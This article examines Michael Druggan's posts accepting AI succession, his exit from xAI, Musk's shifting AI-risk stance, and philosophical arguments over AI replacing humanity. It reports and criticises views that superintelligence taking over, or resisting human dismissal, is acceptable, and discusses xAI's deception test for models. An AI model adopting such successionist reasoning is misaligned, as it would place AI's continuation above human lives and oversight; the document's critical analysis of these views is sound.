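# Michael Druggan and Elon Musk on whether AI may replace humanity

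## What did Michael Druggan say, and how did he leave xAI?

Michael Druggan is an engineer who worked at xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. He has written on the social network X that humanity could hand the world over to AI systems far more intelligent than people, and that such systems are valuable enough to justify some risk of human extinction. He left xAI, probably in July 2025. It is unclear how much his posts had to do with his departure.

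xAI makes the chatbot Grok and has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. Its founder has long sounded very different from Druggan. When the company launched, Fortune (2023) recalled that Musk had told a meeting of US state governors in 2017 that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".

### Superintelligence, extinction risk and successionism

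Superintelligence, or ASI (artificial superintelligence), means AI that is much more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task, though some writers use a stricter definition. *The Problem*, an essay arguing that AI poses an extreme danger, reserves the term for AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Such an AI would not need human cooperation, whereas one that was only better at intellectual tasks might still depend on people for its factories and power stations.

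Extinction risk is the probability that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Estimates vary widely, even from the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has said he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024 he put the "existential threat" at more than 50%. *The Problem* quotes both figures, but they may not measure the same thing. Only the first has a deadline, and researchers often use "existential" to include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them.

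Successionism is the view that AI may rightly take humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans die out. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Sigal Samuel describes successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution. They think AIs could become morally superior to humans, so they consider it wrong to restrain AIs or even to align them with human values, which means building them so that their aims match ours. They think people should hand over the world to AI and accept extinction if that is the result.

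Samuel's description combines several beliefs that a person could hold separately. For example, someone might calmly accept being replaced by AI and still see nothing wrong with trying to align it first.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) objects to the label on other grounds. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley who reject successionism also want something other than present-day humans to run the future. They want these beings to be transformed humans, such as minds uploaded to computers, whereas successionists would accept machines built from scratch. Torres distinguishes two steps, creating a posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. People who want only the first hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and people who want both hold the replacement view. Torres finds coexistence implausible because such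 advanced beings would have no reason to keep a species that uses resources and contributes nothing they need.

### The "pass the torch" exchange

Druggan stated his position most clearly in a short exchange on X. He began by telling another user "it won't and that's ok", and added that humanity can "pass the torch" to a new species, the most intelligent in the known universe. The quotation circulates without the post he was answering, so the meaning of "it" is uncertain. Most likely somebody had asked whether humanity, or human control, would last.

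Insofar as such a short post contains an argument, it is that the most intelligent species should carry the torch, and humans will soon not be that species, so something else should carry it. Druggan does not explain why intelligence should settle the matter, or say whether the successor would have to be conscious, kind, or capable of enjoying anything. By using the word "species", he puts AI in the same category as humanity, rather than among the things humanity has made for its own use.

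Another user replied that they would prefer their child to live. Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh" ("to be honest"). He may have been partly joking, but taken literally, the reply treats a parent's wish as a bias in favour of one's own. Google co-founder Larry Page made a similar charge against Musk in 2015. According to Vox, he accused Musk of speciesism, meaning that Musk gave humans greater moral weight because they belong to his own species.

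The reply is a weak moral criticism. Selfishness ordinarily means taking more than one's share at other people's expense, and this parent asked only that someone else not die. Calling the parent selfish makes sense only if superintelligence has a claim to exist that the child's survival would block, and Druggan gave no reason to think so.

A third user then said Druggan saw human replacement and extinction as an upside. Druggan disagreed. He wrote that in his ideal future "humans coexist peacefully with ASI", and he did not regard extinction as a gain in itself. He believed superintelligence is so valuable that the risk is worth taking.

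This clarification changes his position less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that a world with humans and no superintelligence is worth H, that superintelligence adds S, and that building it kills everyone with probability p. If the value of superintelligence does not depend on whether any humans are left, building it is worth S + (1 − p)H on average, while not building it is worth H. Building it is therefore better whenever S is greater than pH. Anyone who thinks S is larger than H will build it at any level of risk, even if extinction is certain.

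The calculation is different for a person who values superintelligence only for what it does for people, because that benefit is lost if they die. For that person, the gamble is worth taking only when (1 − p)S is greater than pH, and as p approaches 1, no finite benefit is large enough. Druggan gave no figures and may have some limit in mind, but he named no level of risk at which he would stop, and his phrase "that's ok" suggests that his view fits the first calculation.

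He therefore doesn't fit neatly into the existing categories. He hopes for what Torres calls coexistence, but his willingness to accept humanity losing is closer to the replacement view. He fits Samuel's description of a successionist in being willing to hand the world over to AI and in accepting that this could lead to human extinction. The exchange doesn't show whether he also thinks aligning AI with human values is wrong.

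The Druggan post that one reader gave as the source of the exchange dates from March 24, 2026, according to its ID number. All but the last 22 binary digits of an X post's ID count the milliseconds since a moment on November 4, 2010. If Druggan left xAI in July 2025, he had been gone for about eight months when he wrote the post.

The number dates only that one post. People on X revive old conversations, so the "torch" post or the "selfish" reply could be older. But the replies read like a single conversation, and if they are, none of them can be why Druggan lost his job.

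### The remark on human control

Druggan also commented on whether humans should stay in control once superintelligence exists. He said that a non-benevolent superintelligence "probably just kills us", and readers took him to be dismissing the idea that humans would keep making the important decisions. The date of the remark is uncertain, but Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it at the end of an issue of his weekly AI newsletter in the spring of 2026. Mowshowitz, who thinks the odds are against humanity on its present course, put it under a heading about people who do not worry about AI killing everyone, as a reminder that such people exist.

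One reader found the remark obviously sensible and could not see why Mowshowitz treated it as terrible. The reader asked whether Druggan was saying he wanted superintelligence to exist or only describing a world in which it already did. In a world with several superintelligences, the reader argued, the economy and much else would change at machine speed, and people would be far too slow to run it. The reader could imagine good futures in which a single superintelligence enforces hard limits, especially a ban on creating others like it, and otherwise leaves people a great deal of freedom, but thought even that would hardly count as humans remaining in control.

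A second reader replied that losing control differs sharply from delegating it. Humanity could let AI run much of the world and still keep a path to regaining control over meaningful resources, with people or their descendants becoming superintelligent at their own pace. Permanent disempowerment would close off that path even if nobody died.

The point about speed is good, but it does not answer this objection. Slow owners supervise fast managers all the time, and they are owners because they can dismiss the managers. The harder problem is whether a right of dismissal could be enforced against a system able to resist it, and neither reader offered a way to secure such a right.

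A third reader agreed that the remark was sensible on its own but thought it sounded worse beside Druggan's other posts. This reader remembered Druggan saying that it would be good if superintelligence killed everyone, because superintelligence is the successor species. On that reading, "probably just kills us" implied approval. The reader then searched for proof and found the "pass the torch" exchange, which supports only part of the recollection. It shows that Druggan wants superintelligence to exist, which answers the first reader's question. But Druggan also denies in it that extinction is an upside in itself, which is close to the opposite of what the third reader had remembered.

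Others in the industry also expect humans to lose control. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big labs, who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He told Teslo that he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that he feared this one much less than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo found that many people there regard yielding control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. The lab worker and Druggan make much the same forecast about control, but the lab worker sounds resigned to it, while Druggan sounds content, at least when he writes about passing the torch.

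### The departure from xAI

Much less is certain about how Druggan left the company. July 2025 is the probable date, but it remains unconfirmed.

Anonymous users on the forum of Latenode, an automation-software company, have discussed a case that resembles Druggan's. In an undated thread titled *Worker at xAI fired for tweet about human extinction*, one user reports seeing news that xAI fired an employee over a post that seemed to support human extinction. The user does not name the employee, quote the post or link to the news, and asks whether the person was senior or an ordinary member of staff. Other users suggest explanations, including nervous investors, a clause in the employment contract and earlier warnings inside the company. None of them claims to know what happened at xAI. One admits to not having seen the post, and recommends Latenode's own product for monitoring what employees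 write online.

A second thread on the same forum, *Company worker terminated after controversial social media post about AI replacing humans*, does not name the worker or the company. The two threads show that such a story was circulating, but they are not evidence of what happened to Druggan. An anonymous user chose the word "fired" in the first thread's title.

It is unclear whether one of Druggan's posts led to his departure and, if so, which post it was and who objected to it. It is also unclear whether xAI dismissed him or he resigned. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because an engineer whose manager tells him to stop posting may choose to leave. No reliable account gives a reason from Musk or xAI.

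xAI cannot have dismissed Druggan for his post of March 24, 2026. If it dismissed him for his views, it acted on something he had written earlier, which is plausible. By the spring of 2026 he was well enough known for such opinions that the third reader could describe them from memory, though the memory was partly wrong and may have come from posts he wrote after leaving.

There is also reason to doubt that interest in successionism alone was enough to end a career at xAI. In September 2025, about two months after Druggan probably left, people from the company attended an invitation-only symposium in New York on building an AI that its creators would want to replace humanity, according to Vox. The report doesn't give their names or opinions, so they may have gone to listen or to argue. But the event was private, and Samuel could attend only after agreeing to name nobody except the keynote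 speakers, whereas Druggan wrote under his own name on a social network that Musk owns.

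## What have Musk and xAI said about AI and the future of humanity?

Elon Musk has said since at least 2014 that AI could destroy humanity. He has often retold his quarrel with Larry Page over whether humanity's survival should matter more than AI's. He presents xAI's mission as a way to keep humanity alive. Since mid-2025 he has sounded more resigned, and in August 2026 he reportedly told staff that humans will inevitably lose the ability to control AI.

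### The quarrel with Larry Page

Page called Musk a speciesist, and Musk accepted the label. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) gives the fullest eyewitness account in *Life 3.0*. He was a guest at a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, threw in Napa Valley on July 18, 2015, where Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon rather than carbon.

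Tegmark does not record Musk's answer, but Musk has described it himself. In an April 2023 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, he said there had been witnesses and gave his reply as "yes, I'm a 'speciesist,' OK? You got me", according to The Christian Post. NTD's *Musk Warns AI Could Destroy Civilization, Says Google Co-Founder Seeks ‘Digital God’* adds that he asked Page in return, "But what are you?" His biographer Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, reports the answer slightly differently: "Well, yes, I am pro-human". Calling himself pro-human concedes less than calling himself a speciesist, because someone can be pro-human for reasons other than membership of the species. In Isaacson's version Musk gives such a reason, calling human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe.

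The accounts disagree about the date, as Business Insider pointed out. Isaacson places the argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with two guests, places it at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015. The later date is much more likely. Tegmark, who was there, names the day, and Musk told Carlson that Google had acquired the AI lab DeepMind by then, a deal that Google announced in January 2014. Musk and Page had argued about AI for years, often late at night at Page's house in Palo Alto, so they may well have had a similar quarrel in 2013 that Musk or Isaacson later merged with this one. The Ringer (2026), reporting on a later court hearing, sets the conversation at Page's home.

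Accounts also differ on how far Page went. Metz and colleagues report that he predicted humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Isaacson writes that Page asked why a consciousness replicated in a machine would be any less valuable. Tegmark remembers Page dismissing the question of whether machines would have to be conscious as a red herring, which suggests that Page's case did not depend on machine consciousness.

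Musk's own account of Page's views is the harshest. He testified in April 2026 that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Someone who would accept the death of all humans provided the machines lived on is a successionist, whereas expecting free digital minds to bring about a good future is an optimistic forecast. Page may have held both views, and he may have made the harsher remark on another occasion, but the claim rests on Musk's word. Page did not comment to the Wall Street Journal.

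### Page's place in the founding of OpenAI

Musk has long said that the insult led him to found OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman and others. He repeated this on April 28, 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its beginnings as a nonprofit. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he told the jury, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). He had told the story in interviews and to Isaacson, but TechCrunch's *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that this was the first time he had told it under oath. Musk also said he settled on an open-source nonprofit because it would be the opposite of Google.

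The timing fits, since Musk dined with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the party, and they founded OpenAI before the end of the year. But Musk had been trying to keep Google from dominating AI well before the party. In late 2013 he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop Google buying DeepMind, and Musk told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that Page should not control the future of AI. In May 2015 he met President Obama, by his own account to warn him about AI, though OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him in court whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety. Musk calls the insult "the last straw", which is more accurate than his testimony, because Google's power over the field would have worried him even without the insult.

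The insult did not end the friendship at once. Metz and colleagues report that Page and Musk met again on August 14, 2015, when DeepMind's ethics board gathered at SpaceX, but say the two stopped speaking soon after that summer's party. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI scientists, to OpenAI. Fortune (2023) also traces the real break to that hire.

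Musk also had a reason to stress the moral side of the story in court, because his case depended on the claim that others had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. But he did not invent the story for the trial, since he had told it in 2023, before he sued. The jury rejected his suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### The public warnings

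By the time of the party, Musk was already one of the best-known people warning about AI. Physics Today quotes him calling it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a 2014 speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared its developers to the man in stories who is sure he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water, and said this never works out. Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*, also recalls two 2017 posts in which Musk called AI vastly more of a risk than North Korea and said competition between countries for AI superiority would most likely cause a third world war.

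In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. The letter called for AI companies to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He incorporated xAI in Nevada the same month. Within weeks he announced plans for a chatbot called "TruthGPT" (Associated Press, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’*, 2023).

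The estimate most often attributed to Musk is a 10 to 20% chance that AI will annihilate humanity. In March 2024, at the Abundance Summit, a technology conference in California, he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that the chance was about that high. He was borrowing Hinton's estimate and offered no calculation, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk itself. It is better evidence of how Musk reasons about the risk, because he also said at the summit that the probable good outcome outweighed the bad one, which means he thought a risk of that size was worth running.

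Musk still said AI "could kill us all" when he testified in April 2026. He told the jury he wanted a future like *Star Trek* and feared one like *The Terminator*.

### xAI's mission and the argument from curiosity

Musk announced xAI on July 12, 2023, with the stated aim to "understand the true nature of the universe". Under SpaceX's ownership, the company became SpaceXAI on July 6, 2026. In October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Constantin (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* that Musk had given no date for the change.

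Musk also presents xAI's mission as a way to make AI safe. Henshall (2023) reports in *What to Know About Elon Musk's New AI Company, xAI* that Musk said on the day of the launch that a maximally curious AI, one trying to understand the universe, would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". Musk had made the claim more cautiously to Isaacson a few months earlier, saying that such an AI would *probably* want to preserve humanity, as an interesting part of the universe.

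The argument is that developers can give an AI a governing desire to understand the universe. Such an AI would find a universe with people in it more interesting than one without them. It would preserve what interests it, and therefore humanity.

Jess Whittlestone, then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Henshall that it was unclear what "maximally curious" would mean for an AI. Researchers can't fully understand current models or predict their behaviour, and Whittlestone saw nothing in Musk's approach that would solve this. Developers who could reliably give a superintelligence a chosen desire would already have solved much of the problem, and they could then choose a better one than curiosity, such as concern for people's welfare.

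Even if xAI managed it, an AI deciding what to do with the Earth would compare people with whatever else it could build or study using the same land, energy and matter. People are surely more interesting than an empty planet, but Musk gives no reason to think they would be more interesting than, say, an enormous telescope or a thousand newly designed species.

Finding something interesting also does not entail keeping all of it. Entomologists who love beetles still kill and pin them. If the AI learned a little less from each additional person, it would stop adding people once it could learn more by using the same resources elsewhere. It could keep a few thousand people, or none if detailed records or simulations served just as well. Curiosity does not protect against cruelty either, because experiments often teach more than observation, and people behave in very interesting ways during wars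 and epidemics.

A defender of Musk could reply that people are most interesting when they are free, so an AI that confined them would make them less interesting to study. Biologists do want to see animals in the wild and not only in cages, and a curious AI might keep people in something like a nature reserve. But those people would depend on the AI staying interested in them, and a mind that learns much faster than humans change might run out of things to learn about them.

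The argument also fits badly with what Musk said to Page. He told Page that human consciousness was precious, but the AI he describes would keep people alive for what it could learn from them, and it might share none of the concern that made him object to Page.

At the trial, Musk compared superhuman AI to a very smart child: parents can't control the child once it has grown up, but they can instil honesty, integrity and being good, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a better safety argument than the one from curiosity, because its direct goal is to make AI good. But it still assumes that the AI will adopt the values it is taught, and AI developers lack the shared human nature that helps parents teach their children.

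### What xAI's safety documents say about losing control

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 puts the dangers under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. On loss of control, the company says it is hard to specify particular scenarios, and concentrates on tendencies that could make one more likely, such as deception. Its main safeguard is a threshold on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise states to be true. The company undertakes to deploy a model only if it is dishonest in fewer than half of the cases.

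Testing for honesty fits Musk's hope for an AI that seeks the truth. But a model could lie in 49% of test cases and still pass, and a model that passed easily could still resist being switched off. xAI sets no threshold for curiosity or attachment to humanity, so its decision to release a model doesn't depend on the qualities Musk thinks would lead AI to spare people.

xAI also publishes "model cards", which correspond to the documents in which OpenAI describes a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card" in court, Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?", as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports. On September 29, 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that asks companies building the most advanced models to set up internal controls and outside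 audits.

### Resignation and the race to build it first

Musk's tone had changed by July 2025, the month Druggan probably left xAI. While presenting Grok 4, a new version of the company's chatbot, Musk asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and predicted that it would most likely be good. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility of a bad outcome, and added, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, also quotes him calling the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

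This remark is consistent with Musk's earlier warnings, since someone can dread an event and still want to witness it. He dropped the suggestion that fear of a bad outcome should stop the work, but he did not lower his estimate of the danger or say that such an outcome would be acceptable. The remark would be more natural from a spectator than from Musk, who was then launching a product he called the smartest AI in the world.

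Musk went further in August 2026, when he addressed the staff of Cursor together for the first time since SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion. Cursor makes a tool for writing software. The Information reported that he told the staff AI would inevitably become so advanced that humans could not control it, and that SpaceX's AI division therefore had to build it before other companies did. No full transcript is public, so his exact reasoning is uncertain.

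Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, argues that this makes no sense, because if nobody will be able to control AI, it should not matter who builds it first. The comparison with a child suggests a possible reply. Parents who cannot control an adult child may still have shaped its character, and whoever builds the first uncontrollable AI might similarly decide what it cares about. Musk's position is coherent on that reading, but it also assumes that the AI's values will last and that his company would choose and instil them better than its rivals would. Landymore found no coherent case in Musk's reported remarks for trusting his company more than its rivals.

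The forecast in the August statement agrees with Musk's 2014 warning, in which he mocked the man who was sure he could control the demon, but the plan contradicts his warnings. In 2023 he asked the whole industry to pause. In April 2026 he testified that humanity could avoid AI "killing us all" only by denying control of the technology to people who wanted to profit from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

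In July 2026 Musk also conceded to The Economist's editor-in-chief that OpenAI, his earlier attempt to build a safer rival, may have sped up the race he hoped to slow. He said he had backed it to offset Google's grip on AI, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had raised the same concern about xAI in April 2023, before he became one of its advisers. He wrote that a major new developer would probably increase competitive pressure, and that companies racing ahead may sacrifice safety.

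## Where do Druggan and Musk really disagree?

Michael Druggan and Elon Musk disagree most clearly about how bad it would be for AI to outlive humanity. It is unclear whether they also disagree about how likely that is. Both favour building superintelligence despite the danger.

Musk has put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 10 to 20%. Druggan gave no figure in the posts people quote. He said a superintelligence that isn't benevolent would probably kill everyone, but he didn't say how likely developers are to build one. Musk's figure is not unusual in the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, a rival of xAI, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hubinger was backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading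 labs of "gambling with our lives". Evidently, people who agree that the risk is serious can still disagree about whether to work on the technology.

Musk and Druggan disagree about how bad human extinction would be. Musk told the psychologist Jordan Peterson in July 2024 that he was "a speciesist in favor of humans instead of machines" (Faithwire, 2024). Druggan would also prefer humans to survive, but he thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to justify risking their extinction.

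As for whether to build it, Musk owns a company that is trying to, and Druggan worked there. In the month he launched xAI, Musk called artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, "inevitable" and said he did not want to be a spectator, according to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.*

### A worked example

Two people can disagree this deeply and still make the same choice. Neither man has put numbers on the possible futures, but suppose both value a good future with humans and superintelligence at 100, and a future in which nobody builds superintelligence at 70. They differ only over a future in which AI survives and humans don't, which is worth 0 to Musk and 80 to Druggan.

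If the risk of extinction is 20%, building superintelligence is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 to Musk, and 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96 to Druggan. Both scores are higher than 70, so both men build it. They part only at higher levels of risk:

| Risk of extinction | Building, for Musk | Building, for Druggan | Not building, for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 98 | 70 |
| 20% | 80 | 96 | 70 |
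| 30% | 70 | 94 | 70 |
| 50% | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| 100% | 0 | 80 | 70 |

Above 30%, Musk should stop. Druggan never should, because even certain extinction scores 80.

More generally, if E is the value of a future with AI and no humans, building is the better choice as long as the risk is below 30 / (100 − E). If E is 60, for example, the limit is 75%. If E is above 70, a world of AI alone is better than a world of humans without superintelligence, so building is the better choice at any level of risk.

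Musk's limit of 30% also applies only if he can choose the future worth 70, and he has said he can't. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video about Grok's breakdown in July 2025, includes a clip of him saying of AI, "It's happening whether I do it or not". If that is true, he has to compare the risk if his own company builds superintelligence first with the risk if a rival does. Suppose the risk is 50% if his company is first and 60% if a rival is. Building is then worth 50 to him and leaving it to rivals is worth 40, so he builds at a risk far above his limit.

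Musk doesn't need to be certain that his rivals will build for this argument to work. If there is a 90% chance that they go ahead without him, staying out is worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 43, which is still less than the 50 from building. But if the chance is only 50%, staying out is worth 55, and he should stop building and campaign for everyone else to stop too. A lot therefore depends on whether an agreement to stop is possible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* quotes a reply to Musk in which Rob Bensinger points out that people can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Musk also has some influence over the odds, since every company that builds because it expects its rivals to build gives them the same reason to do so.

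Druggan has much less reason to care which company wins the race, because with the same risks of 50% and 60%, the two options are worth 90 and 88 to him.

### The case for succession

Druggan's posts are too short to make a full case for accepting a successor, but others have made one. They include Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and pioneered reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards by trial and error. David A. Price interviewed him for a Wall Street Journal essay about people Price calls the "cheerful apocalyptics". Price was used to optimists who think developers can align AI with human interests, and to pessimists who want to stop AI development before it kills everyone. The cheerful apocalyptics ask why human extinction would be such a big deal.

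In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore recounts that Sutton told Price there is nothing sacred about humanity or its biological form, and that most species go extinct. Sutton called humans the most interesting part of the universe for now, but said a time might come when they no longer are. He thought replacing them would be OK if they were really holding the universe back. Musk expects a curious AI to spare people because they are interesting, so he needs Sutton to be wrong that this could change.

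Sutton also compares creating AI to having children, and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an older version of this comparison, a vision of a "post-biological" world in which the "children of our minds" flourish after taking over from humanity. The comparison has some force, since most parents expect to die before their children and are glad if their children surpass them. But a parent who had good reason to fear that one child would kill the others would want some way to stop it. People also have duties to the children they already have, so the parent Druggan called selfish had a point.

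In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton made a separate argument that succession will happen whatever people want. He argued that no government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole, and that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level. Over time, he said, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

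The first step is less secure than it looks, since countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government. The last step is plausible for a very large gap in intelligence, though among humans the most intelligent are seldom the most powerful. Even if all four steps hold, they only support a forecast, and people can still try to delay something inevitable, as doctors do with death. Sutton needs his claims about value to argue that succession is welcome. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* quotes a 2015 talk in which he imagined AI killing everyone and asked whether it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life".

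Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the New York symposium that people from xAI attended, is more selective. He argues that humanity should yield only to a worthy successor, an AI valuable enough that leaving the future to it would be acceptable. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast, he says the series explores which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future". At the symposium, he described consciousness as a flame, perhaps the most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. If AI could spread the flame further and experience bliss that people can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't they let it?

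On Faggella's view, an AI that felt nothing would let the flame go out, so developers should not hand over the future until they can build a better AI.

Druggan also wrote about passing the torch, but asked only that the successor be the most intelligent species. He hopes for peaceful coexistence, but doesn't say that an AI would lose its value by killing everyone. He may well have conditions that he left out of a few casual posts. As written, though, his position would allow successors that Faggella would reject.

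### Objections and replies

Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) starts from Musk's quarrel with Larry Page. Alexander had assumed that the two sides' values were irreconcilable, but found he could imagine futures that would put him on either side. In one, people and AIs live together peacefully for a while, and some of them merge. Humans eventually stay on Earth or die out, while the AIs settle the galaxy. These AIs have art, philosophy and political squabbles, and remember humanity fondly. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It has no art, is not conscious, and does science only to make better paperclip machines. Alexander expects something in between by default.

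Some of the apparent disagreement about values may therefore be about which of these futures is more likely. Someone who thinks the second is much more likely could reject Druggan's 80 without giving humans special weight just for being human.

Even if the AIs turned out well, Alexander would still resist. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would fight them. He argues that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, so it is strange to call humans speciesist for wanting to live. He bases this on the rights to life, liberty and property. He says he would be most willing to accept a successor that did not take over by force.

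A successionist could reply that people make AI and so owe it something, whereas the aliens are strangers. But parents' duties to a child do not give the child permission to kill the neighbours. A better reply is to accept Alexander's condition and aim for a peaceful handover, in which people gradually leave more of the world to AI and perhaps have fewer children. Druggan's ideal future meets this condition, but his gamble violates it by exposing billions of people to a risk of death that they never agreed to. Musk's gamble does the same, even though he may regret the deaths more if he loses.

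Price objects to any ranking of beings by intelligence because it undermines the idea that humans have equal worth. If a superintelligence matters more than a person because it is cleverer, then it seems a physicist matters more than someone with a severe intellectual disability.

Successionists could answer that everyone above some threshold counts equally, but that would also protect humans from AI. They could instead say that the gap between a superintelligence and any human is so large that differences among humans hardly matter. But this makes human equality only approximate, and most people who believe in it think it is exact. Their most promising answer is to rank futures rather than individuals. They can hold that everyone has the same rights while believing that a universe full of AI would contain more of what matters. But then they can't use the AI's greater intelligence to justify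 killing anyone, so Alexander's objection to replacement by force still applies.

An AI that displaced humanity might also not be conscious. Alexander thinks the end of all consciousness could be a total loss. If people are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete them will be at least as conscious as they are. But consciousness might accompany only a few kinds of information processing. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and current AI has nothing like them.

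The point about brain waves is weak evidence, because the only beings people confidently regard as conscious have brains, and a mind built differently might not need brain waves. There is no good evidence on the other side either, because chatbots learn to talk about feelings from human writing, so what they write about their own feelings tells us little about whether they have any. Faggella can answer that this uncertainty is why humanity should wait, but he would need a reliable test for consciousness to know when to stop waiting. Page dismissed the question of consciousness as a red herring, but he would still need to explain why a galaxy in which nobody experiences anything would be good.

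Druggan's answer is unknown, but doubt about whether the successor would be conscious could change his decision. Suppose a conscious successor is worth 80 and an unconscious one nothing. Druggan would then value extinction at 70 or more only if he were at least 87.5% sure that the successor would be conscious. If he were only 50% sure, E, the value of extinction, would fall to 40, and he should stop building once the risk passed 50%.

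### Is Musk on humanity's side?

Musk told Peterson that if humans won't be on "team human", nobody will. But opposing Page may not be enough to put someone on that team. Torres argues that many people who reject successionism still want transformed humans to replace our species. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who says people must merge with machines to survive and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised. If Musk shares Altman's view, he and Druggan disagree about who should replace humanity, and neither is defending humanity as it is now.

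Musk's own words give this some support. Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* reports that, well before he founded xAI, he said humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. Otherwise, he warned, they could end up like monkeys, confined to small pockets of the Earth. He added that he was "still pro-humanity", and seems to have meant merging as a way for people to survive. He also told Peterson that Page wanted everyone to upload their minds and become robots, and presented this as a reason to favour humans. Peterson saw little difference between such a future and the death of humanity. Musk therefore rejected one of the transformations that Torres considers typical of Silicon Valley, though he had recommended another.

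Alexander doubts that merging would help for long. He points out that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but it would be a terrible idea, and combining a brain with a tool is much harder than combining an arm with one. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. Merged humans might likewise keep up with AI for a few years and then fall behind.

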